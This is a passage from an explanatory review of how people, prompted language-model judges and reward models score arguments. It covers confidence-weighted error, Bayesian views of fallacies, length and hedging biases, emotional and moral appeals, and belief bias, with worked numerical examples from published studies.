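CW-POR = (sum of c over wrong verdicts) / (sum of c over all verdicts)

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts and is wrong three times with confidence 0.8 and right seven times with confidence 0.6. Its plain error rate is 30%, but its confidence-weighted rate is 2.4/6.6, or 36%. A weighted rate above the plain one means that the judge is more confident when it is wrong, so its confidence is a poor way to filter out errors. In the experiments, confidence was usually lower for wrong verdicts, although Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, often stated high confidence in its mistakes.

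Judges chose the persuasive falsehood over the plain truth often enough for Agarwal and Khanna to warn against relying on such judges, but the design doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion, because every test paired a forceful falsehood with a plain truth. The TruthfulQA questions also target common misconceptions, so a small model might have picked the false answer even if both sides had been equally plain. Agarwal and Khanna didn't test this and, unlike LoFa, didn't screen for questions that the judge could already answer correctly.

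### When a "fallacy" is good evidence

So far a high score for a fallacy has counted as a mistake. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, dispute this. They regard the classic fallacies as forms of argument that can be strong or weak depending on their content, and they measure that strength with Bayesian probability, which describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

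odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

"Nobody has found lead in the town's water, so the water is free of lead" is an appeal to ignorance, and its strength depends on whether anyone has tested the water. Suppose we initially think there is a 20% chance of lead, so the odds that the water is clean are 4 to 1. If a laboratory has run a test that misses lead 5% of the time and gives a false alarm 2% of the time, the probability of finding no lead is 0.98 if the water is clean and 0.05 if it isn't. The ratio is 19.6, so the odds rise to about 78 to 1 and the chance of lead falls to about 1.3%. If nobody has tested the water, there will be no finding whether or not it contains lead, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of lead stays at 20%. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, therefore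 call the textbook examples weak rather than unsound.

Appeals to authority work the same way, with the source's reliability in place of the test's. If an expert endorses 90% of true claims in her field and 20% of false ones, her endorsement should raise a belief from 50% to 82%. An endorsement from an actor who endorses true and false claims equally often should not change the belief. *Argument Content and Argument Source*, by Hahn, Harris and Corner, examines source reliability in more detail.

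This makes GPT-4's susceptibility to appeals to authority in LoFa seem slightly more reasonable. If a model assigns its answer a 95% probability and an expert of this quality contradicts it, the probability should fall to about 81%, so the model should keep its answer. If three independent experts contradict it, the probability should fall to about 17%, and the model should change its answer. In LoFa, however, the authorities are fabricated, and all the arguments reach the model through one conversation. A model should give much less weight to three unverified reports from one speaker than to three experts it can check.

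The Bayesian reply means that a scorer shouldn't give every appeal to authority or ignorance a low mark. The lay readers in the Amsterdam experiments seem to have made a similar distinction when they rated a personal attack as reasonable if the person's record bore on the claim and unreasonable if it didn't. But the reply doesn't excuse every fallacy or error. It is hard to think of probabilities that would make an equivocation good evidence, and a wrong mathematical solution doesn't deserve a higher mark for persuasive wording. People can also defend almost any argument by assuming that its source is reliable.

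## Do longer and more confident arguments score higher?

In a widely used dataset from Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych, crowd workers chose the more convincing of two debate-portal arguments in 11,650 pairs. In *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017) found that always guessing the longer argument matched the workers' choice 77.3% of the time. A model that Habernal and Gurevych had built from many hand-crafted features of the text reached 78.1%. The two methods also did well and badly on the same topics (a correlation of 0.96), so the model had probably learned little more than length.

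The best model that Potash and colleagues tested reached 82.5%, but it ignored word order. It couldn't distinguish "fear breeds violence" from "violence breeds fear", so it can't have been assessing the reasoning. They also tried to measure factual support by comparing each argument with Wikipedia. This worked as well with about 38,000 random articles (76.4%) as with 30 articles chosen to fit the topics (76.3%), and its successes again closely matched those of the length rule.

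Experts' scores are related to length too. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained models to predict the three experts' average scores for the 304 debate texts. A model that used only measures of length, such as word and sentence counts, predicted overall quality with an average error of 0.36 on the three-point scale, compared with 0.45 for always guessing the average score. Length helped to predict cogency (0.37 against 0.44) about as much as effectiveness (0.33 against 0.39), and adding seven other kinds of features barely changed the results. They say this casts doubt on the validity of the scores.

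Toledo and colleagues at IBM tried to limit the effect of length by accepting only arguments of 8 to 36 words and pairing only those whose lengths differed by at most 20%. Picking the longer argument matched the annotators' choice 55% of the time, compared with 76% on a filtered version of the older collection. The lower figure is partly a result of the pairing, which left annotators little difference in length to respond to. It therefore doesn't show that they were indifferent to length.

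The length limit also has drawbacks. The plain speed-limit argument has 60 words, and even its conclusion plus either supporting sentence would be too long. Wachsmuth and Werner object that the limit rules out deeper reasoning, and Toledo's team concedes that a scorer trained on such short texts may not handle long ones correctly.

### More reasons or more padding?

Longer arguments may deserve their higher scores because they contain more reasons. When Habernal and Gurevych asked annotators to explain their choices, most said that the argument they chose had more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning. The expert scores also fit this explanation. Among the specific qualities, length helped most in predicting whether the premises were sufficient, cutting the average error from 0.39 to 0.30, and hardly helped in predicting clarity (0.40 to 0.38).

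However, someone impressed by a long text may say that it had more detail whether or not the detail mattered. To separate the effect of length from that of relevant detail, a researcher has to change one without the other. For example, one version of the speed-limit argument could add a sentence about how many pedestrians cars have hit on those streets, while another uses the same number of words to repeat that safety is important. A judge who responds to reasons should raise the score only for the first version.

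Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran the padding half of this test on five reward models, using school mathematics questions. Each question had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a wordier version of the correct answer, which averaged 477. They measured how often each model scored each version of the correct answer above the incorrect one. Padding doesn't change whether a solution is correct, so this rate should be the same for both versions.

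All five models failed the test, but in different ways. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when both were of ordinary length, but often scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models penalized padding, sometimes scoring padded correct answers below incorrect ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A small language model wrote the padded versions, so part of the penalty could be for errors it introduced.

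Prompted judges mostly still favour longer responses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, reports that they favoured longer responses more than human annotators did, by 4.7 points on average. The difference was +11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and −1.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. The cases that annotators judged to be ties are more telling, because people saw no advantage in the longer response. When a model judge picked a winner in those cases, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

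Such a bias can be hard to see in a judge's overall accuracy. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures it by splitting the test cases in two:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

Suppose a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when that answer is longer and 50% of the time when it is shorter, a bias of 40 points. If the better answer is longer in three quarters of the test cases, the judge's overall accuracy is 80%. If writers then pad bad answers until the better answer is longer in only a quarter of cases, the judge's accuracy falls to 60%.

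The paper found a similar drop for a related bias towards answers that contain more information. Its judges, which assessed answers about images, were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases, but did only slightly better than chance when it was misleading in 50%. So even real added content is a reliable sign of a correct answer only when that content is usually true.

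Longer arguments tend to persuade more often as well as score higher. On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change it. *ARGUS* (2026) found that longer replies there were more likely to earn one. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), language models that could write longer messages changed other models' answers more often, especially on factual questions. Neither result shows whether added reasons or padding made the difference, because writers can use extra length for either.

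### Correcting a score for length

The simplest remedy is to estimate how much of a score comes from length and subtract it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write this as

corrected score = original score − g × length

where *g* is the scorer's reliance on length. If length is the only feature in question, *g* is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores to the lengths in a sample of answers. Here is a made-up sample of four:

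| Length in words | Original score | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | +2.1 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 5 | +0.7 | 5.7 |
| 300 | 4 | −0.7 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 7 | −2.1 | 4.9 |

The first step is to subtract the average length, 250 words, from each answer's length and the average score, 4.5 points, from its score. The second is to multiply each answer's two differences, add up the products to get 700, and divide by the sum of the squared length differences, 50,000. This gives *g* = 0.014 points per word, or 1.4 points per 100 words. The last step is to subtract 1.4 points for every 100 words above the average length and add 1.4 for every 100 words below it. The corrected scores no longer have a linear relation to length, and the 200-word answer now scores higher than the 400-word one.

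The formula corrects for length whether or not the extra length improved the argument. If the 400-word answer scored well because it gave two more good reasons, the correction removed points the answer deserved.

The correction also holds only for the sample used to estimate it. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that fits a curve instead of a straight line. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a standard set of instructions. But that figure pools answers to different questions, some of which need long answers. Training compares answers to the same question, and among those, the four newest reward models scored shorter answers higher after the correction. In three of them, this bias was larger than the original one.

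Penalizing length can shorten a model's answers as intended but also make the model more confident and less accurate on some factual questions. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a modern reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token, roughly a word or part of a word. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

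Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length pushed the model toward confidence instead. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers without them. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts, which would lower accuracy regardless of any change in confidence.

### How judges treat hedged answers

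*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, the clearest test of how hedging affects prompted judges. A judge sees a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the model's answer is correct. The researchers added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to the answers without changing their content. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

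| Judge | Plain answer | Confident phrase added | Hedge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Four of the five judges marked down hedged answers, by between 3 and 47 points, while GPT-4 Turbo scored them slightly higher. Adding confident phrases also lowered scores a little. The judges generally preferred plain statements, which already sound certain. Some of the added phrases were also clumsy ("5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds"), which might help explain the lower scores.

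In a second task, where judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, even GPT-4 Turbo was biased. It picked the correct response 92.9% of the time when both were plain, and 86.3% when only the correct one had a hedge. For Llama 3 8B, the figure fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is below chance. The researchers also had the 70B Llama compare a stronger GPT model with a weaker one. It preferred the stronger model's responses 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% when those responses had hedges added.

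Confident phrases and hedges hardly affected human judges' accuracy. Nine people, three for each version, marked 100 of the question-answering items. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers, 87.3% with confident phrases and 87.0% with hedges, a difference of about one judgement in 300. The experiment is too small to rule out a drop in accuracy of a few points, but it would probably have detected one as large as GPT-4o's, whose accuracy over all the right and wrong answers fell from about 90% to 80%.

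These people had the reference answer in front of them, though, and so had no need to guess from the tone. Someone who scores an argument usually has no answer key, and neither do most reward models. Fein and colleagues therefore come closer to the usual situation. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers, and argued that a competent reward model should rank the four possibilities like this:

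right and direct ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models reversed the end of this ranking, scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. The five include some of the best reward models of early 2026, so the problem is not limited to the judges of 2024.

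Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty without retraining by removing the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct versions of the same answers. Afterwards, every model scored direct answers higher on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it didn't. The models apparently had some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a general penalty for hedging had masked it.

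### Stories, emotions and hedges in real arguments

In everyday arguments, hedges come mixed with everything else. Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, looked for their effect in two datasets: about 5,300 of IBM's short arguments with their quality scores, and 11,567 Change My View comments, some with a delta and some without. They counted hedges with a word list and used trained classifiers to detect personal stories and emotions. They conclude that storytelling and hedging lower quality scores but help to persuade. These are the results when each feature is tested alone:

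| Feature | Change in IBM score (0 to 1) | Odds of a delta multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Personal story | −0.182 | 1.148 |
| Each additional hedge | −0.011 | 1.030 |
| Hedges as a share of all words (from none to all) | −0.296 | 0.124 |

The last row undermines the conclusion about hedging, because comments with more hedges persuaded more often but comments with a higher proportion of hedges persuaded less often. At five hedges per hundred words, the odds of a delta are about 10% lower than at none. Long comments contain more hedges and, as *ARGUS* found, also persuade more, so the positive result for the number of hedges may be an effect of length. The proportion is also unreliable for very short comments, where a single hedge makes up a large share of the words. Testing hedges and length together would help to settle this. The word list is also crude, because it includes "should" and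 "can" and so counts "they should be mandatory" as hedging.

The evidence that stories persuade is stronger than the evidence that they lower IBM scores. *ARGUS* controlled for length and for differences between authors, and found that a story multiplied the odds of a delta by about 1.86. In the IBM data, the classifier found stories in only 45 of the arguments, and the effect of storytelling on the score turned positive when Quensel and colleagues tested many features and their combinations together. IBM's question also gives raters a simple reason to mark a story down, since a friend preparing a speech can't use "I was able to reconnect with a childhood best friend" as is if it didn't happen to them.

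Emotions mostly worked the same way in both datasets. Arguments that the classifiers associated with guilt, shame or disgust did worse, and those associated with fear did better. The classifiers found disgust in 55% of IBM's arguments, which suggests that the label covered something broader. Quensel and colleagues think it was closer to indignation. All of these effects are small. The full models, including combinations of features, account for about 4% of the variation in IBM's scores and, on a roughly similar measure, 1.4% of the variation in persuasion.

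### When is confidence a fair cue?

People tend to see confident speakers as more knowledgeable, competent and credible, which psychologists call the "confidence heuristic". *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) cites 2004 work by Price and Stone on this tendency and offers it as one reason why language models were more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to succeed. The models' messages were also longer and more elaborate, so the comparison doesn't show how much confidence contributed.

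The same paper notes that the effect can reverse once listeners learn that a confident speaker's claims were false. It also found that the models' advantage shrank over time, perhaps because participants got used to their style. Listeners who keep dealing with the same speaker can therefore punish overconfidence. But crowd workers who score arguments see only one text by a stranger and never find out whether it was right, so the writer isn't penalized for overconfidence.

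Whether to trust a confident speaker depends on the speaker's calibration. A speaker is calibrated if the claims they make with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. If two calibrated advisers disagree, it is sensible to favour one who is 90% sure over one who is 60% sure. But if an adviser is always 90% sure and is right half the time, their confidence is no reason to favour them. Someone who has followed a single adviser for years can learn to discount that adviser's confidence, but a judge who compares strangers has to take their confidence at face value, which is fair only if all of them are calibrated.

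Confidence helps in choosing between claims only if it tends to be higher for right claims than for wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. An adviser who is right 60% of the time and says "60%" about everything is perfectly calibrated, but gives no help in choosing between their claims. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the model became more confident under the length penalty, but the chance that a random correct answer came with more confidence than a random wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65 (0.5 would be no better than guessing).

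Training can also reward calibration directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far forecasts are from the truth. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right. If it says so, its average reward is 0.64. If it claims certainty, it gets 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.60, and if it says 50% it gets 0.55. So honesty pays best.

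A model can get a perfect Brier score by stating zero confidence in answers it knows to be wrong, but it would earn a reward of 0. An honest model with a chance *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so it always gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

This reward requires an answer key, and nobody has one for whether a town should lower its speed limit. A scorer can still check whether the wording of a conclusion fits the premises. In the plain speed-limit argument, the premises support the conclusion that a lower limit would "probably" make the walk to school safer. If "probably" were changed to "certainly", the premises would no longer be sufficient, so a scorer that rewards the change favors a less cogent argument.

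## Do emotional and moral appeals raise the score?

The polished speed-limit argument opens with a parent burying a child. Several fallacy datasets treat any appeal to emotion as a fallacy, but *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* objects that fear is justified if the house is burning. Likewise, if cars are killing children on a town's streets, alarm is fitting, and a speaker who evokes it draws attention to something that matters. The polished argument is weak because its evidence from the next town doesn't support its conclusion, and opening with a statistic instead wouldn't make it any stronger.

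A correlation between emotion and scores therefore can't show that a scorer is making a mistake. Arguments about children's deaths are more emotional than arguments about parking fees, and may also give weightier reasons. As with length, a better test is to vary only the emotion and see whether the score changes. This test is imperfect because vivid wording can make a reader notice a good reason they would otherwise have skimmed over.

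### Turning the emotion up and down

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, ran a test of this kind on 250 pairs of English or German arguments. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but one was emotional and the other plain. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional one to be calmer and the plain one to be more emotional. Crowd workers rated a sample of the rewrites 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the original content. Five people then chose the more convincing argument in the original pair and in three versions with one or both arguments rewritten. Nobody compared an argument with its own rewrite, because people might then have answered based on their views about whether emotion should count.

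Making an argument more emotional or calmer left the verdict the same in roughly 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. Chen and Eger called a change positive if an argument did better when it was more emotional or worse when it was calmer. In three sets of parliamentary speeches, positive changes were more common than negative ones by 8 percentage points on average. In arguments from a debate website, the two were about equally common. In German arguments for factual claims, such as that camels store fat in their humps, emotion hurt more often than it helped, with negative changes in 30% of cases and positive changes in 14%.

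Chen and Eger conclude that when emotion has an effect, it more often helps. But this conclusion depends on three of the five datasets coming from parliaments. Averaged over all five, positive changes exceed negative ones by less than 2 points.

Even the lead in parliamentary speeches might not be an effect of emotion. If someone prefers the emotional argument in the original pair, the method can only record a positive change, and if they prefer the plain one, it can only record a negative change. Suppose people prefer the emotional argument in 60% of the original pairs and the plain one in 40%, and they randomly change their minds 40% of the time. Then 24% of cases will count as positive and 16% as negative, an 8-point lead even though emotion had no effect. To rule this out, we would need to know how often people change their verdict when they see the same pair twice.

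Chen and Eger tested 11 language models as judges. The models had similar overall rates, with 48% to 68% of verdicts unchanged, but they matched people's verdicts on individual pairs little better than chance. The prompt also affected the verdicts. When its sample answer mentioned a logical fallacy, emotion hurt more often than it helped in two of the weaker models.

### Hiding a fallacy without raising the score

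*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, whose authors include Chen and Eger, applied the same idea to bad arguments. The team took 200 short arguments from educational websites, 40 for each of five fallacies: faulty generalisation, personal attack, appeal to popularity, false cause and circular reasoning. Four language models then produced 800 emotional versions, meant to keep the fallacy, by adding a personal story, a vivid image or loaded words. For example, a circular claim that being overweight shortens life because it is unhealthy became a claim about a "heartbreakingly" shortened life. For each of the 1,000 arguments, three people named the emotion they felt most strongly, picked one of the five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

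| Version | Fallacy identification (F1) | Convincingness (standard deviations from the average) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| Vivid image added | 0.505 | 0.012 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| Personal story added | 0.468 | 0.096 |

Emotional wording made fallacies harder to identify but barely made the arguments more convincing. On average, it lowered the F1 score for identifying the fallacy by 14.5%. The share of arguments that readers considered fallacious at all fell from about 91% to 86%, a relative drop of 5.5%. Convincingness rose by only 0.04 standard deviations.

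The small rise is about what we would expect if emotion raised the score only by hiding the fallacy. Readers who saw no fallacy in an argument rated it about 0.9 standard deviations above average, and readers who saw one rated it slightly below average, a gap of about one standard deviation. If emotion hides the fallacy in 5 more arguments out of 100, the average rating should rise by about 0.05 standard deviations. This calculation is rough, and it assumes that noticing a fallacy lowers the rating. Liking an argument could also make people look less hard for flaws.

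The arguments were also so weak that 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible. Emotion might raise a subtler argument's score more by hiding its flaw, because the reader would have fewer other reasons to reject it.

There are also reasons to doubt the drop in detection. In a preliminary check, 11% of the rewrites had not kept the original fallacy, and a reader who correctly noticed the change would have been marked wrong. The team then dropped the rewriting method that most often damaged the reasoning, so the problem was probably smaller in the main study. None of the arguments were sound, so we can't tell whether readers became worse at distinguishing good arguments from bad or just more reluctant to call anything a fallacy. Agreement between readers was also weak, with kappa ranging from 0.014 to 0.591 for fallacies and from −0.005 to 0.139 for emotions.

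The experiment tests emotional wording more than emotion itself, because readers often didn't feel the intended emotion. In the preliminary check, people saw a different emotion in the text from the intended one 74% of the time. In the main study, readers reported an emotion in only about half of their answers.

Readers who reported fear or sadness identified fallacies less well (F1 of 0.28 and 0.34) than those who felt nothing (0.44), while those who reported enjoyment did best (0.53). Readers who reported any of these three emotions rated the arguments about 0.3 standard deviations more convincing than average. The emotions were not randomly assigned, so some of these differences could come from the arguments rather than the emotions.

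### Which emotions go with high ratings?

*Fearful Falcons and Angry Llamas* (Greschner and Klinger, 2025) recorded which emotions 300 German arguments about factual claims evoked in readers and how convincing readers found them. Arguments that evoked pride were rated the most convincing, followed by joy and interest, and those that evoked anger were rated the least. But readers reported pride only four times, and their agreement on emotions was close to zero (alpha = 0.04).

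A larger study gives a similar ranking. Greschner, Weber and Klinger (2025), in *Trust Me, I Can Convince You*, gathered 4,000 judgements of 800 arguments from IBM's collection and from Habernal and Gurevych's. Participants imagined a speaker making the argument at a town-hall meeting, then rated their own emotions and how convincing they found it. Convincingness correlated at 0.58 with trust, 0.51 with relief, 0.47 with pride and 0.45 with joy. The correlation was −0.22 with anger, −0.23 with disgust and almost exactly zero with fear.

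These figures are a poor guide to which emotions to evoke. Trusting an argument is close to finding it convincing, and people may get angry because they have already rejected a claim. The emotion also depends heavily on the reader. One argument for mandatory retirement mainly evoked guilt, disgust, relief, sadness and surprise in its five readers, whose ratings ranged from 1 to 4. A ban on plastic bottles might frighten someone who makes them for a living but please their neighbour. This may be why Greschner, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Categorical Emotions or Appraisals*, could predict convincingness better from readers' appraisals of an argument, such as whether it is pleasant or has consequences for them, than from the names of their emotions.

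The pattern is unstable. Fear, for example, was associated with higher ratings of the fallacious arguments but had no relation to convincingness in the town-hall study. Greschner and colleagues note that the town-hall result contradicts Dillard and Anderson's (2004) finding that fear makes arguments more convincing.

### What makes a story persuasive?

Emotion in everyday arguments often comes through stories. *ARGUS*, which linked stories to success on Change My View, also tested which features of a story matter. It trained classifiers on 620 hand-labelled posts and comments and ran them on 963,253 comments. The table shows how the odds of a delta change when a feature increases by one standard deviation, controlling for length, the other features and differences between users.

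| Feature of the story | Odds of a delta multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Curiosity (missing details about past events intrigue the reader) | 1.82 |
| Suspense (hints about what will happen delay the resolution) | 1.16 |
| Event sequencing (events follow an order in time) | 1.06 |
| Agency (clear characters drive the action) | 1.03 |
| Surprise (unexpected information changes the story) | 0.89 |

About 1.1% of comments win a delta, so even curiosity would raise a typical comment's chance to only about 2.1%. The result for surprise depends on how the features were recorded. When the researchers recorded each feature only as present or absent, surprise multiplied the odds by 1.51. Two earlier studies of the forum also found weaker effects of storytelling.

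A story can persuade because it is good evidence. In one thread, the original poster called the advice "be yourself" totally useless. A commenter won a delta by describing how they stopped pretending to be someone else on dates after hearing that advice from parents, friends and finally a date. If the story is true, it refutes the poster's claim, though it would be weak evidence that the advice usually works. A scorer that rewards every story will therefore be right about some arguments and wrong about others, depending on how general the conclusion is.

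### Moral reframing

According to moral foundations theory, people judge controversial issues by five kinds of concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly. In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) describe a "moral empathy gap" between the two groups and recommend arguing from the audience's values. Willer told Stanford News (2015) that most people argue from their own values instead, and that this is less persuasive. In one example from Feinberg and Willer's experiments, cited by Kodapanakkal and colleagues in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, an appeal for same-sex marriage described same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic Americans".

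Unlike emotional rewording, reframing changes the premises. A campaigner for the lower speed limit could say that it is unfair for children who can't drive to bear the risk from people who do, or that a loyal town looks after its own. Readers who care more about loyalty may find the second premise more acceptable and so rate the argument as more cogent. That is a mistake if the appeal to loyalty only makes the campaigner sound like one of them, but not if loyalty really is a reason to lower the limit. It is at least debatable, for example, whether the patriotism of same-sex couples is a reason to let them marry.

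The evidence that moral reframing persuades is mixed. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) studied how moral framing affects climate change attitudes and conservation behaviour. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) tried to replicate it in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, using an analysis fixed in advance. In both their studies, appeals to conservative values failed to close the gap between liberals and conservatives in environmental attitudes and intentions. This counts against one prominent use of reframing, though it might still work on other issues.

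Moral arguments may be no more persuasive than other kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?* summarises Kodapanakkal and colleagues' finding that moral and economic arguments about new technologies were about equally effective at changing minds. But the moral arguments could also make people less willing to compromise, a drawback that a score based only on changes of opinion would not measure.

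### Moral appeals written and judged by models

In *The Moral Debater*, Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022) extended IBM's Project Debater to automatically generate arguments that target particular moral values. A user supplies a topic, a side and a set of moral concerns. The system searches 400 million news articles for relevant sentences, keeps those that a classifier links only to the chosen concerns, and assembles the claims and evidence into an argument.

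Three liberals and three conservatives ranked three versions of each argument by effectiveness. The version built on care and fairness had the best average rank (1.72, where 1 is best), followed by one with no moral filter (2.08) and one built on loyalty, authority and purity (2.20). Conservatives favoured the care-and-fairness version even more than liberals did (1.63 against 1.80), contrary to what moral reframing would predict.

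This is a poor test of moral reframing because it had only six participants and because the filter did not make the arguments more conservative in their values. When two of the researchers marked the arguments' moral content, loyalty, authority and purity made up 66% of it in the version meant to stress them and 68% in the unfiltered version. Filtering for care and fairness did work, raising their share from 32% to 53%.

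Newer language models use moral language without special filters. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a study by Carrasco-Farre, who found more moral language, including words for both virtues and wrongs, in persuasive arguments by Claude 3 Opus than in human ones. According to the survey, the moral language contributed to the model's persuasiveness, but a difference in word frequency can't establish that. To test this, researchers would have to remove the moral language and see whether the arguments persuaded fewer people.

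A model judge may also react to emotional words in a moral claim. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested seven models on short claims with reasons. One claim is that a woman is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary. In an unreasonable version, the reason is that she cheated on him. They added phrases expressing an emotion, such as "feeling joy", to both the reasonable and unreasonable versions. This shouldn't change which reason is better, but when the emotion was negative, Llama 3.1 8B rated the unreasonable claims higher than the reasonable ones in 20% of groups of claims. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in only 3% to 4% of groups.

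Saim and Jiang report that people don't show the same systematic shifts, but they tested only four people, on descriptions of everyday conduct instead of these claims. Negative emotions changed the four people's average ratings by −0.26 to +0.85 points on a seven-point scale. An emotion can also be relevant when judging conduct, since someone who feels remorse about an action may deserve a little more sympathy than someone who feels proud of it.

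## Do judges reward arguments they already agree with?

A resident who already wants a lower speed limit may score both versions of the speed-limit argument high, and one who opposes it may score both low. Their scores would then depend mostly on the conclusion rather than on the reasoning or rhetoric. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, whether or not the reasoning is good.

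The classic experiments are in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). Students read a passage containing two premises and said whether a conclusion followed. In one passage, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although this is true. Both premises could hold even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that students accepted.

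| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, validity made no difference to how often students accepted believable conclusions, but it made a difference of 38 points for unbelievable ones. The later experiments ruled out some effects of wording, and the third stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion logically followed. In these later experiments, validity made a difference of 20 to 24 points for believable conclusions and 47 to 49 points for unbelievable ones.

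One explanation is that people check the logic mainly when they dislike the conclusion. Another, also described in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2018), is that they do check, but fall back on belief when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. The students' explanations show at least that some of them ignored the premises. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected it. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people also spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them, and judge them weaker.

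### Ratings of everyday arguments

Belief affects quality ratings too. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 Americans how true they considered eight political claims. The participants then read an argument for each claim and rated, from 1 to 6, how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Half of the arguments were good, and the other half contradicted themselves. For example, one argument for legal abortion included the claim that abortion treats human lives as disposable.

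Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Each additional point of belief in the claim, on a seven-point scale, raised the rating by 0.20, so the firmest believers rated the same argument about 1.2 points higher than the firmest disbelievers. A self-contradictory argument would therefore score as well as a good one if its reader's belief in the claim was 3.4 points higher.

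Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, found the same pattern in three experiments. The claim in their title depends partly on the materials, because they compare the effect of going from one extreme of belief to the other with the effect of the quality difference they built into the arguments. If the bad arguments had been worse, quality would have looked more important.

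Unlike the syllogism experiments, the study of 112 Americans found no sign that readers were less sensitive to quality when they agreed. Belief shifted the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. If that holds generally, a panel with equal numbers from each side could still rank arguments by quality, while a one-sided panel would favour its own side. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found that 840 British adults favoured their own side when rating arguments about immigration. IBM's question tells annotators to disregard their own opinions, but this may not prevent favouritism. The American participants were told to rate only the support for the conclusion, and their beliefs still affected the ratings.

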